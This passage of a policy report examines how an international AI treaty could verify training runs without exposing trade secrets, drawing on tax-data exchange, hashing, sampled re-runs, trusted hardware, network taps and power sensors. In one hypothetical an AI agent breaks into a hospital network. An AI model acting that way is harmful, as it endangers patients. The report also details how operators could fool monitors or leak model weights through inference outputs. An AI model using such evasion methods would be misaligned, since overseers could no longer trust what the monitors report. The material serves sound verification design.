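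The secrets still affected the outcome indirectly. Negotiators limited the visits and let the host control access, partly to reassure companies and biodefence laboratories. Those limits made the visits less likely to find anything, and Mahley could then argue that even a small risk to secrets was not worth taking. An AI treaty could have the same problem if each concession to developers made it less useful to governments. Negotiators should therefore test early whether an inspection that protects secrets can still detect a violation. The American law of 1999 proposed trial visits at companies during the negotiations for much the same purpose.

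Frontier AI is also easier to list than biology, because it involves few companies and data centres. That advantage would shrink if the treaty also covered small models, which thousands of organisations can train or modify. The treaty should also state that shielding an item by the agreed procedure is not evidence of guilt. Otherwise, a developer that protected its code would risk the suspicion Mahley described.

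The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. The United States agreed in 2022 to explore possible verification measures again. According to CBW Events, which follows the talks, a working group was still negotiating a draft decision at its eighth session. Once a verification proposal has failed, it may take decades to get another.

### What tax authorities exchange about multinationals

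Tax authorities routinely exchange confidential company data without sending inspectors across borders. A multinational can reduce its taxes by moving profits on paper to a low-tax country. In 2015, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G20 agreed on country-by-country reporting to help governments find such cases.

The duty applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The OECD estimated that this threshold would exempt 85–90% of multinational groups but still cover about 90% of corporate revenue. An AI treaty would need to set its threshold in compute instead of revenue, because a new laboratory can train a very large model before it sells anything.

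The parent company normally files one report with its home tax authority within a year of the end of its financial year. For each country, the report gives the group's revenue, profit, tax paid and accrued, capital, accumulated earnings, number of employees and tangible assets. It also lists the group's companies and their main activities. The home authority sends the report to other countries where the group operates, if they have an exchange agreement. If the home country does not collect or exchange reports, another country can, under certain conditions, require the local subsidiary to file one. In an AI treaty, a similar rule would let a country such as Malaysia demand basic facts about a training run from a foreign developer whose home state had failed to declare it.

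The figures can show officials where to look without revealing most business secrets. Suppose a group reports €9 billion of profit and 1,200 employees in one country, or €7.5 million per employee, but earns only €50,000 per employee everywhere else. The report gives officials a reason to ask questions, though it does not prove that the group has avoided tax or reveal how any of its products work. Officials could likewise use the chip numbers and power consumption in an AI declaration to pick sites for closer inspection.

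The rules also limit how officials may use the reports. Officials can use them to assess the risk of tax avoidance, to compile statistics, and as a starting point for an audit. They may not use them to calculate a company's tax by dividing its worldwide profit among countries according to a formula. If a tax authority does this anyway, its government has promised to give up the adjustment when the company's case reaches talks between the two countries. This gives the company a practical remedy that the chemical weapons treaty lacks. The remedy works because the misuse results in a tax bill, which the company can see and the government can cancel. Misuse of an AI declaration would rarely produce such a document.

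Before a country receives any reports, it must have the laws and systems to keep them confidential. Countries that do not meet these conditions can still send reports. Other governments review whether each country follows the rules, and a government can suspend exchanges after a serious breach. In a treaty among rivals, sending without receiving may be politically impossible, since few states would disclose their training runs and learn nothing in return. This arrangement could still suit smaller countries that host data centres but have no secure office to store foreign files.

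Some of the same data is now becoming public. A 2021 EU directive requires multinationals that operate in the EU and exceed the €750 million threshold to publish a shorter version of these reports. EU countries may let a company leave out an item for up to five years if publishing it would seriously harm the company's commercial position, but the company must disclose and explain the omission. It cannot leave out data on countries that the EU lists as uncooperative on tax. A public AI tier could allow similar but much shorter delays.

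### The right to refuse

Older tax treaties protect trade secrets more simply, by letting states withhold them. Article 26 of the OECD Model Tax Convention, a template for agreements between two countries, provides for the exchange of information that is foreseeably relevant to taxes. The recipient must keep this information as secret as information it collects at home, and may normally show it only to people involved in taxation, including courts. Paragraph 3 lets a state refuse to supply information that would disclose a trade, business, industrial, commercial or professional secret, or a trade process.

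The OECD's official commentary tells governments not to interpret the trade secret exception in tax agreements too widely, and to consider whether the taxpayer's interests really justify refusing to share information. Accounts and other financial records do not normally qualify, while a secret formula or manufacturing process might. If a contract mentions such a formula, the government can remove that part and send the rest. The state decides whether to use the exception, so a company cannot necessarily stop its government from sharing a secret.

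This clause could defeat the purpose of an AI treaty if it were copied directly, because it would let states withhold trade secrets. A tax authority can assess most companies without knowing how their products work, but some checks on a training run may require access to the information the developer wants to hide. A state that could withhold every trade secret might submit a declaration that named its data centres but omitted how they were used. The clause would do less harm if it applied only to copies sent abroad, and if the state still had to give inspectors another way to check the same fact.

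### The breach in Bulgaria

On 15 July 2019, Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency discovered that someone had broken into its databases. By then, a significant amount of the data had gone to the media. The agency said the breach affected 3% of its databases, and Tax Notes reported that the leaked records covered about 4 million living Bulgarians and 1.1 million who had died.

OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019) says that the stolen files included information Bulgaria had exchanged with other countries under the Common Reporting Standard and an EU directive. Under the standard, banks report foreign residents' accounts to their government, which passes the information to the account holders' home countries. The statement does not mention country-by-country reports, so the breach mainly shows what happens when a receiving office fails to secure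 data, not how well companies' data in those reports is protected.

The Global Forum, which oversees these exchanges, quickly suspended them for Bulgaria and sent data security experts. Other governments did not have to send Bulgaria data until it had fixed the problems and passed a review. Switzerland, for example, announced that it would withhold 2018 account data due at the end of September 2019, according to International Adviser's *Switzerland stops information exchange with Bulgaria*. The breach did not involve the system that carries files between tax authorities.

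Bulgaria was receiving data, so it should already have passed the security assessment that the Global Forum requires before exchanges begin. That assessment evidently did not prevent the breach, and the OECD acknowledged that no process can rule breaches out entirely. The leak was also public, which helped because the Global Forum can suspend exchanges over a breach only after someone notices it.

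People whose data leaked had some legal recourse. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case against the Bulgarian agency that a person's fear of future misuse can count as damage, and that the agency has to prove its security was appropriate. But the court was applying the EU's data protection law, which protects individuals, so a developer whose chip numbers leaked from the same agency could not rely on it. An AI treaty's members could give companies a similar right and require the office that leaked the data to prove its security was appropriate.

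Suspending exchanges after a breach would also be harder under an AI treaty. When other countries stopped sending account data to Bulgaria, its officials lost a tool against tax evasion, but the rest of the network could continue. If the United States and China were the main parties and one of them suffered a breach, suspending declarations to that country would leave it unable to monitor the other's developers, which are among the largest in the world. It might then suspect that the other country was using the breach as a pretext. The treaty could instead let the recipient's officials read the affected files in a reading room at the sender's embassy, without taking copies, until their own office was secure again.

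## Can a declaration be checked without revealing the secret?

Weights, training code and training data are safest in the developer's own building, but a treaty partner has little reason to believe a declaration about files that only the developer has seen. Researchers have proposed letting a computer examine the files and report only whether they match the declaration. For a training run, the developer and its government would together be what the researchers call the prover, which must show compliance, and a treaty partner or an international inspectorate would be the verifier, which checks it. The aim is similar to that of centrifuge hall inspections, which let inspectors confirm what a plant was doing without learning how its rotors worked.

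Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), describe an ideal system in which the party being checked could show that all its computations followed the rules without revealing anything else about them. They do not expect any real system to be perfect, but they think two designs could come close. Both designs depend on cryptographic commitments (short codes that fix the content of a file without revealing it) and on a data centre that both sides have inspected.

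### From checkpoint to verdict

During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which hold the model's current weights and whatever else the program needs to continue from there. The work between two checkpoints is a segment. A verifier could check a declared run in five steps:

1. The developer computes a hash, a short code, for every checkpoint and for the training code and data behind each segment.
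2. The developer's government puts the hashes in its declaration.
3. The two sides draw some segments at random.
4. A cluster of chips that both sides have secured re-runs those segments and compares the results with the declared checkpoints.
5. Only the word "pass" or "fail" leaves the cluster.

A common hash function turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters, called a hash. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. A developer that has declared a file's hash therefore can't swap the file later without the verifier noticing. The hash of a large file of weights reveals nothing useful, but a competitor could work out a short fact from its hash. If a file contained only the start date of a training run, the competitor could hash every date in the year and look for a match. The developer can prevent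 this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

One hash can cover many checkpoints. In a Merkle tree, the developer hashes each checkpoint, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training runs, uses these trees. If the verifier asks for one of 100,000 checkpoints, the developer needs only about 17 other hashes to show that it belongs to the declared tree. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working software prototype that hashes and signs the files from a training job, but it handles only models for tables and images.

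The developer must commit to its files before anyone knows which segments the draw will select. Otherwise, it could make only those segments accurate and invent the rest. SciCheck bases the draw on a number that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. Two governments could also generate the number together. Each commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can control the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a design for monitoring a data centre's network.

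Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the checking cluster. The verifier would supply and operate the chips so that it could trust the result. The prover would control the room around them, blocking radio signals, stopping people from carrying out storage devices, and limiting the data sent out over the wires.

### How many segments are enough?

If a fraction p of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

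1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 5% of segments are false, 60 random checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, whether the run has 1,000 segments or 100,000. If only 1% are false, the verifier would need about 300 checks for the same probability. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would find a false segment with 96% confidence if 0.1% were false.

In the earlier example of a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 5% of the run would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the level at which the European Union requires a developer to notify the Commission. A developer could train another large model with that much computation, so the parties might want more than 60 checks.

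Re-running segments takes less computation if they are short. Suppose the run used 100,000 chips for 150 days. If the developer divided it into 1,000 segments, checking 60 of them would repeat 6% of the computation, which would take a cluster of 1,000 of the same chips 900 days. If the developer divided it into 100,000 segments of about two minutes each, the same cluster could check 60 of them in nine days.

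However, shorter segments mean more checkpoints. If the model had 1.7 trillion parameters and each checkpoint used 12 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint would take about 20 terabytes and all of them about 2 million terabytes. SciCheck reduces the storage by drawing segments to check after each pass through the training data and letting the developer delete the rest. A developer may train a large language model on most of its data only once, so a treaty could require a draw every day instead. The developer would then store less than 14,000 terabytes of checkpoints at a time, plus the segments already drawn. One check a day would occupy the cluster for under four hours. Over 150 days, the checks would have a 95% chance of catching a developer that had falsified 2% of the run.

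The formula assumes that the verifier picks each segment independently. If the verifier chose six blocks of ten neighbouring segments, and the false segments were all in one stretch of the run, the 60 checks would be little more informative than six independent ones, and the chance of finding the falsehood would fall to roughly 26%.

It also assumes the cluster always detects a false segment and never rejects a true one. If it detected only 80% of false segments, 60 checks would catch a 5% falsehood 91% of the time, which is still useful. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the cluster wrongly rejected 1% of true segments, an honest developer would have a 45% chance of failing at least one of 60 checks. The cluster should therefore repeat any failed check before it releases a verdict.

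### Why an honest re-run may not match

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000 if it added from left to right, but as 1,010 if it added the two fours first. AI chips keep more digits, but they perform enormous numbers of additions, often in an order that varies between runs. A different type of chip may also round differently.

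The verifier therefore has to accept results that are close enough. *OVIG* (2026), which checks later stages of training that a customer pays another company to do, accepts differences up to a set limit. SciCheck compares the error with the distance the weights moved during the segment. A wide margin could let a false segment pass, while a narrow one could fail an honest developer. Baker and colleagues note that in some training experiments, random hardware differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. Inference, the use of a finished model, is easier to repeat because the developer can convert the model's calculations to whole numbers, which computers add exactly.

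A re-run that matches the declared result does not prove that the declared training took place. Baker and colleagues distinguish a faithful record, which gives the declared result when someone re-runs it, from a unique one, which nobody could practically have produced without doing the declared training. A developer might construct a record that is faithful but not unique. To make this harder, the treaty could require random starting weights and a random order for the training data. The verifier could also check that each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it saw most recently, as real models tend to do.

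Another possible deception is to join the records of two different runs. The only false segment might be the one at the join, and 60 draws from 100,000 segments would have a 0.06% chance of selecting it. The verifier would need a test that needs little enough computation to run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates its own data as it learns, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. This is a serious gap because developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences and that new attacks could appear.

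### Evidence from the chips and cables

Re-running checks the work a developer has declared, but the verifier also needs evidence that the hashes describe what the chips actually did. To collect it, one of the two designs by Harack and colleagues uses security features inside the AI chips to produce the commitments, and the other uses separate devices on the network. Both then use the jointly inspected data centre to check the files.

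Baker and colleagues add analog sensors, which measure physical signals such as power use. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace some of the trusted hardware with mathematics. The table compares the four methods.

| Method | What the verifier learns | Hardware both sides must trust | Cost or error measured so far | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Which program ran, and the result both sides agreed to release | The AI chips and main processors | About 1–3% of speed when well configured | On sale, but vulnerable to a hostile operator |
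| Network taps | Hashes of the traffic, then a pass or fail | No single processor in one design, but the site and checking cluster must be secure | No hardware test yet | Designs and simulations |
| Analog sensors | Whether the chips' power use fits the declared work | The sensors and the recordings they compare against | One false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip | Laboratory experiments |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a stated calculation gave the stated result | None in common | 41 seconds to about two minutes to prove parts of a test on small models | Research prototypes |

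Confidential computing protects data from the machine's operator and produces a signed statement of which program ran. Companies including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it, according to Baker and colleagues. Britain's AI Security Institute used the technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

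The protection need not slow the chips much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work with and without it on one machine with Nvidia B200 chips. Inference slowed by about 1–3% on a well-configured system, but by 30–40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so an independent test would be useful. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also reports a fairly stable loss of speed on an older chip. With protection on, the larger of the two models tested could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

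Security is a much bigger obstacle than speed. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks in which someone with physical access to a computer attaches a device to its memory and extracts secrets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix would require changes to the processor, but that computers in tightly guarded data centres are safer because attackers cannot easily reach them. This protection would be less reassuring under a treaty, because the company guarding the data centre would be the one under inspection.

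*PAL*M* (2026), a system for confirming properties of AI models, assumes that Nvidia's H100 hardware is trustworthy and does not try to defend against physical attacks. Rival governments could not make that assumption. Harack and colleagues propose that both sides inspect all the relevant hardware and monitor it continuously. Inspection might not be enough if a flaw was built into the chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

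### Taps on the network

A network tap copies or records data passing through a cable. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most about a computation, but Baker and colleagues point out that these connections carry terabytes a second and often use proprietary technology. Taps between servers are easier to install but reveal less. They could still fill a one-terabyte drive about every ten seconds, so they would have to record random samples or process the data immediately.

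Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring a data centre's external connections. Their device hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the original data, and the verifier can later ask a secure facility to check it. The device also removes ways for the developer to hide messages, for example by overwriting unused fields in the traffic and sending packets on a fixed schedule.

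The design does not need a processor that both sides trust, because passive optical splitters give each side a copy of the light in the fibre. The developer can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them. Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a second that a typical link at a data centre's edge can carry. They expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

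A tap could help detect a copy of the weights leaving the site, which counting chip-hours cannot do. The main gap is that inference may not repeat exactly, so a dishonest operator could hide a little information in each of the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that re-runs the model with the same recorded random seed and counts the tokens that differ. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still escape under this kind of check. In their worst case, a data centre with 200,000 busy chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, and they cite recent work suggesting that this is possible without much loss of speed.

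### Sensors on the power supply

A data centre's operator controls the software on its chips and could falsify the chips' activity logs. A sensor on the power cable does not depend on this software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested such a sensor on an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering prompts or training a small model.

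Kimpson's detector learned only from recordings of permitted work, meaning inference and idling. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When it monitored the chip continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training in the test, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

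Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of both training and inference. According to Kimpson, two 2026 studies reached 97% and 98% accuracy this way, but detection in one fell to 43% against a disguise its detector had not learned. Kimpson's method avoids this weakness because the verifier doesn't need to anticipate how an operator might cheat, but it depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. An incomplete recording often causes constant alarms, which alert the verifier to the mistake. If the operator corrupts the recording, however, the detector can miss hidden training without raising an alarm. A verifier can run known training as a test, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

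The results may not carry over to a large data centre. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data to estimate the rate well, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the verifier would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating. The model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator that adjusted its disguise to fool this detector. Kimpson also treated all training as forbidden. Under a treaty that allowed training below a limit, the verifier would have to distinguish allowed training runs from forbidden ones, which is probably much harder.

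*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) takes a slower approach that may suit long runs better. The method uses a power meter to look for training that is hidden among declared inference and has many chips working in step. Its statistical test lets the verifier check the evidence at any time without raising the chance of a false alarm. It catches most runs with hidden training within a day, a delay that would hardly matter for a training run that takes months.

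### Proofs without trusted chips

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation on secret data gave a stated result without revealing the data. The verifier can check the proof on its own computer, which would suit rivals well. However, producing the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove how a model performs on a test. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so it can't adjust them to get a better result. Producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only some of the model's operations. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. The method does not prove how the developer trained the model, because it leaves out the calculations that adjust the weights.

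*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves training steps, but only for a small set of weights added to an existing model. In the smaller of its two settings, each step takes 16.8 seconds to prove. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours, although the verifier could check the combined proof in 132 milliseconds. Proving all of a leading model's training is therefore far from practical. A treaty might instead use zero-knowledge proofs for narrow claims, such as that a declared model scored below a limit on a particular test.

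### Work that nobody declared

These hashes and proofs cover only declared work, so a developer could make perfect commitments for one training run and not disclose another. To detect the omission, the verifier would need to compare the declared work with all the work the chips could have done.

In the earlier example, 100,000 chips ran for 150 days, or 360 million chip-hours. To estimate how many of these hours the declared 5 × 10²⁶ operations needed, the verifier has to guess how efficiently the developer used its chips. If the chips averaged 39% of their peak speed, the declared run used nearly all the hours. If they averaged 50%, it used only 278 million, and the other 82 million would have been enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, one and a half times the threshold in California's law. The same evidence could therefore mean that the developer was inefficient or that it hid a large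 run.

Better power measurements could narrow this range, because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) studies how tightly a verifier could limit hidden computation this way. A verifier cannot simply convert energy use into a number of operations, because chips also use power to move data and while idle. Baker and colleagues think external measurements are best suited to agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing.

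Sensors cannot monitor a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. To find one, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction. They also propose three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Developers could regularly send employees to a nearby office run by the verifier, so that a whistleblower's visit would look like any other. These programmes could start before the new hardware was ready. But a state could limit a secret project to a few loyal people, and it will need fewer of them as AI does more of the work.

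### A cluster full of secrets

The checking cluster would be an attractive target for spies. Re-running even one segment requires its starting checkpoint, which contains a complete, partly trained copy of the model. Re-running fewer segments therefore does little to limit what an intruder could steal.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that offers a way to reduce the loss. It divides a model into blocks of layers and commits to the data passing between them. A customer can choose some layers and training steps to re-run in protected hardware. If a treaty used this method, the cluster could check part of a model without receiving all its weights at once. But over many checks the cluster might still handle every part, so it would have to erase each one before accepting the next.

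A separate cluster at each developer's site would limit the damage from a break-in to one company and keep the weights where they are. But the verifier would have to travel more, spend more, and protect its chips in a building the developer controls.

### When rivals trust no common chip

Suppose China wanted to check an American developer that trained on Nvidia chips. China might suspect that Nvidia had built in a way to fake the result, while the developer might suspect that any Chinese replacement chip would copy its weights. According to Harack and colleagues, inspecting the full structure of an advanced chip destroys it, so examining a finished chip would not resolve either suspicion.

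The divided control that Baker and colleagues propose would help with the second suspicion. China could supply and operate the chips, and the Americans could ensure that almost no information left the room. The developer would have to convert its code for the Chinese chips, and the margin for rounding errors might have to be wider. Simulating Nvidia's chips on trusted hardware would be more exact, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

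Simpler monitoring devices would be easier to trust than AI chips. Harack and colleagues point out that these devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make them together in an older factory. They think the devices might be ready after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to become widespread. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

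### What a yes or no can reveal

Even one-word answers can reveal a secret if the verifier gets enough of them. Suppose the verifier knows that a model has between 1 trillion and 2 trillion parameters. If it may ask whether the number is above 1.5 trillion, then base each new question on the previous answer, ten questions would narrow the range to about 1 billion. The treaty should therefore fix the questions and their number in advance. The cluster could also give one verdict for a whole training run instead of 60 separate ones. It could release that verdict at a set time, because a quick result might suggest a small model.

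Agreeing on the questions is harder when the verifier wants to test a model for dangerous abilities. The developer could prepare the model to pass a test it has seen, but it can't be sure that an unseen test isn't designed to extract a secret. Baker and colleagues suggest having the approved program enforce limits, so that the verifier could use a secret test to question the model but not to read its weights. The developer would still have to accept that the unseen questions could reveal a small amount about its model.

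## How would a tiered regime handle one company's training run?

Alder is the fictional company that owned 500,000 of its country's 850,000 AI chips in an earlier example. Suppose that Alder and its rivals Birch and Cedar are American, and that the United States and China have agreed to keep every training run below 10²⁷ operations. Alder plans to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, using 100,000 chips at one site from 1 March to 28 July.

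The four tiers below are illustrative, and no government has proposed them as a package. The ranges come from official statistics, the limits on readers from the chemical and nuclear inspectorates, and the on-site checks from verification research. The periods and deadlines are suggestions unless the text names a source.

| Tier | Contents | Who holds it | For how long | Who may object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
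| 1. Public | The country has 750,000 to 1 million AI chips, and all declared runs passed | Anyone | Permanently | A company, before publication, if rivals could use the range to estimate its chips |
| 2. Treaty partners | 850,000 chips, their total power use and the number of large runs | One office in each partner government | As long as the treaty lasts | A company, but only to correct an error |
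| 3. Named officials | Alder's sites, the chips at each, the run's dates, test verdicts and hashes of its files | About 20 readers | Until a year after the model's release, except for the hashes | Alder, to a particular reader or item |
| 4. On site | Weights, code, training data, logs and the exact compute | Alder | Until a year after the final verdict | Alder, to a new question, before checking starts |

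### Before, during and after the run

On 30 January, Alder tells the American national authority when and where the run will take place. The authority compares this with its chip register and the site's power supply, then sends out the tier 3 file. Inspectors need the dates in advance to know when to watch the site, but the dates are still sensitive then, so it matters that few people can read the file. If each reader had an independent 1% chance of leaking the file in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 readers and 87% with 200.

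The file gives the size of the run only as "below 10²⁷ operations". A reader who had the exact figure could work out how efficiently Alder uses its chips. The reader can calculate from the limit only that the chips stayed below 77% of their peak speed, which anyone in the industry would have guessed. The exact figure stays at the site, where the checking cluster compares it with the limit.

During the run, Alder sends hashes of its checkpoints, code and data every day, and the cluster re-runs a segment chosen at random. China receives one verdict for the whole run on a date the two governments fixed beforehand, such as 31 August. The public learns the result from the next annual report. That report leaves out the number of large runs, because otherwise Birch could subtract its own runs from the total and find out how many its rivals had finished.

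Delaying verification could further protect some of this information. Harack and colleagues point out that a developer can commit to a fact now and let the verifier check it later. The developer usually wants a long delay, since its secrets lose value in the meantime, and the verifier wants a short one, since a developer that is cheating could continue until the check. A six-month delay would make the check useless for Alder's training run, which lasts five months, but would do little harm for most test scores.

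### Who should receive Alder's data?

Governments can exchange the national figures in tier 2 directly, as the United States and Russia did with figures on their missiles. Each side can then analyse the evidence itself, and the figures contain nothing about Alder's methods. Sending the tier 3 file to Beijing is riskier, because the Chinese government could tell Chinese developers what Alder is planning. An international secretariat could hold the file instead and tell governments only whether the facts are consistent, much as the nuclear inspectorate does.

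The most detailed published proposal would give company data to the rival government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The paper contains a draft treaty under which a technical body would receive declarations and protect commercial and industrial secrets. However, the same treaty article requires this body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. If the rules worked, Alder's secrets would be safe from Birch and from smaller treaty members, but the Chinese government would see them.

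The draft would also ban Alder's run, which is 500 times the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to give the technical body supervised access to all its training code and data before the run started. The body's staff would have to log their access and protect the files against copying. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they could not take away any data or storage devices.

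It is unclear who would end up with the model. The technical body could ask for checkpoints, including the finished model, and it would have to pass on all information relevant to compliance. But another article denies governments access to models they did not train, unless the owner agrees. A real treaty would have to settle which rule takes precedence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they consider a race to superintelligence much more dangerous. Stolen methods would also be less useful under their treaty, at least while it lasted, because the larger permitted runs could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty in Alder's case lets developers keep improving their models, and a leaked method could help a competitor immediately, so it needs stricter limits on what the other government receives. The draft already allows more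 automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sites that matter for national security, and a treaty could apply the same rules to a leading developer's site.

For tier 4, Harack and colleagues prefer a jointly controlled data centre in a neutral country. Nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed, and each side might keep the right to wipe the computers if someone attacked the building. The host country could still seize it or refuse entry to staff. Several centres in different countries would make it harder for one host to demand favours, but Alder would have to send its weights abroad to use any of them. Harack and colleagues also say some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

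A jointly controlled room at Alder's own site would avoid that journey, although China would have more reason to fear tampering. Tampering is probably the better risk to take, because the two sides can repeat a check that looks suspicious but cannot recover stolen weights.

Some checks may also need a human assessor. If the cluster could not decide whether a segment was false, the assessor could look at the relevant files and report only a yes or no. Microsoft and Huawei set some precedent for this by letting governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. But assessors would remember what they read, so Harack and colleagues suggest banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years afterwards. Assessors could read the most sensitive files early in their careers and do less sensitive work while the restrictions lasted. The most extreme version, in which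 they would live in isolation for years, seems unworkable to Harack and colleagues in most cases.

Allies such as Britain might accept a much less intrusive arrangement, though China probably would not. The American regulator would check Alder, and an international body would examine only whether the regulator did its job properly. No file about Alder would then have to leave the United States.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

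The US and Chinese governments have not publicly agreed to exchange any company data. In September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI, which the American side calls "super intelligence", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments described the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, in official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

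The November meetings added subjects but few details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

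The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still to come. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, so a treaty with declarations does not seem close.

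The incident channel could still become a first, small test of how the two governments handle company information. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. He thought the channel's durability would depend on how they protected sensitive information.

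A useful warning need not reveal many of a company's trade secrets. If one of Alder's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would need to know when the attack began, which systems the agent had reached and how to stop it, but not how Alder had trained the agent. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel that the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that current relations allowed.

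### Who decides what counts as secret?

Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state can make information confidential by saying that it is, and the information usually stays confidential until the state agrees otherwise. This would be a poor rule for Alder, because a company can call a fact a trade secret when it is merely embarrassing. For each claim, Alder should have to explain who could exploit the information, how, and until when, not just call it "commercially sensitive". If Alder says that a competitor could use the run's dates to predict a launch in October, it has given a reason to protect the dates until October.

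The information should keep its protection during the review, since nobody can undo a mistaken release. The American authority could decide first, within perhaps ten days. But American officials may share Alder's interest in hiding a fact from China, so China should be able to challenge the decision before a reviewer both governments have accepted. The reviewer would read the information at Alder's site and tell China only whether the claim was justified.

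How long a claim lasts should depend on what it protects. Protection for release dates and most test scores could end a year after the model's release. A claim about a training method could last three years, and Alder could renew it by showing that it still used the method. The authority should warn Alder well before any claim expires, so that Alder doesn't expose a valuable secret by forgetting to renew. Protection for weights should never expire, because nobody needs a public copy of them to check compliance with a treaty.

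Danger to the public should sometimes override a valid trade-secret claim. Suppose a June test shows that Alder's half-trained model can break into a common type of hospital software. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could share details with governments or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A flaw in hospital software would not meet that standard. The draft also lets the United States or China veto the technical body's decisions, but a veto would come too late once the details were published.

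A treaty could set the threshold for disclosure at a serious danger to life and limit disclosure to what people need to protect themselves. The software's maker and the hospitals would learn about the flaw immediately, and the public would learn after the maker had fixed it. Alder's training method would stay secret, and so would the full test transcript, which could help an attacker.

### How much should the public see?

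Alder should get to explain its trade secret claims, because officials can misjudge what a rival could use. Two harmless-looking figures may be enough to estimate a model's size, and an official without technical training could easily miss this. Alder's lawyers could argue that the company should therefore have the final say, but that would also let it hide a failed safety test.

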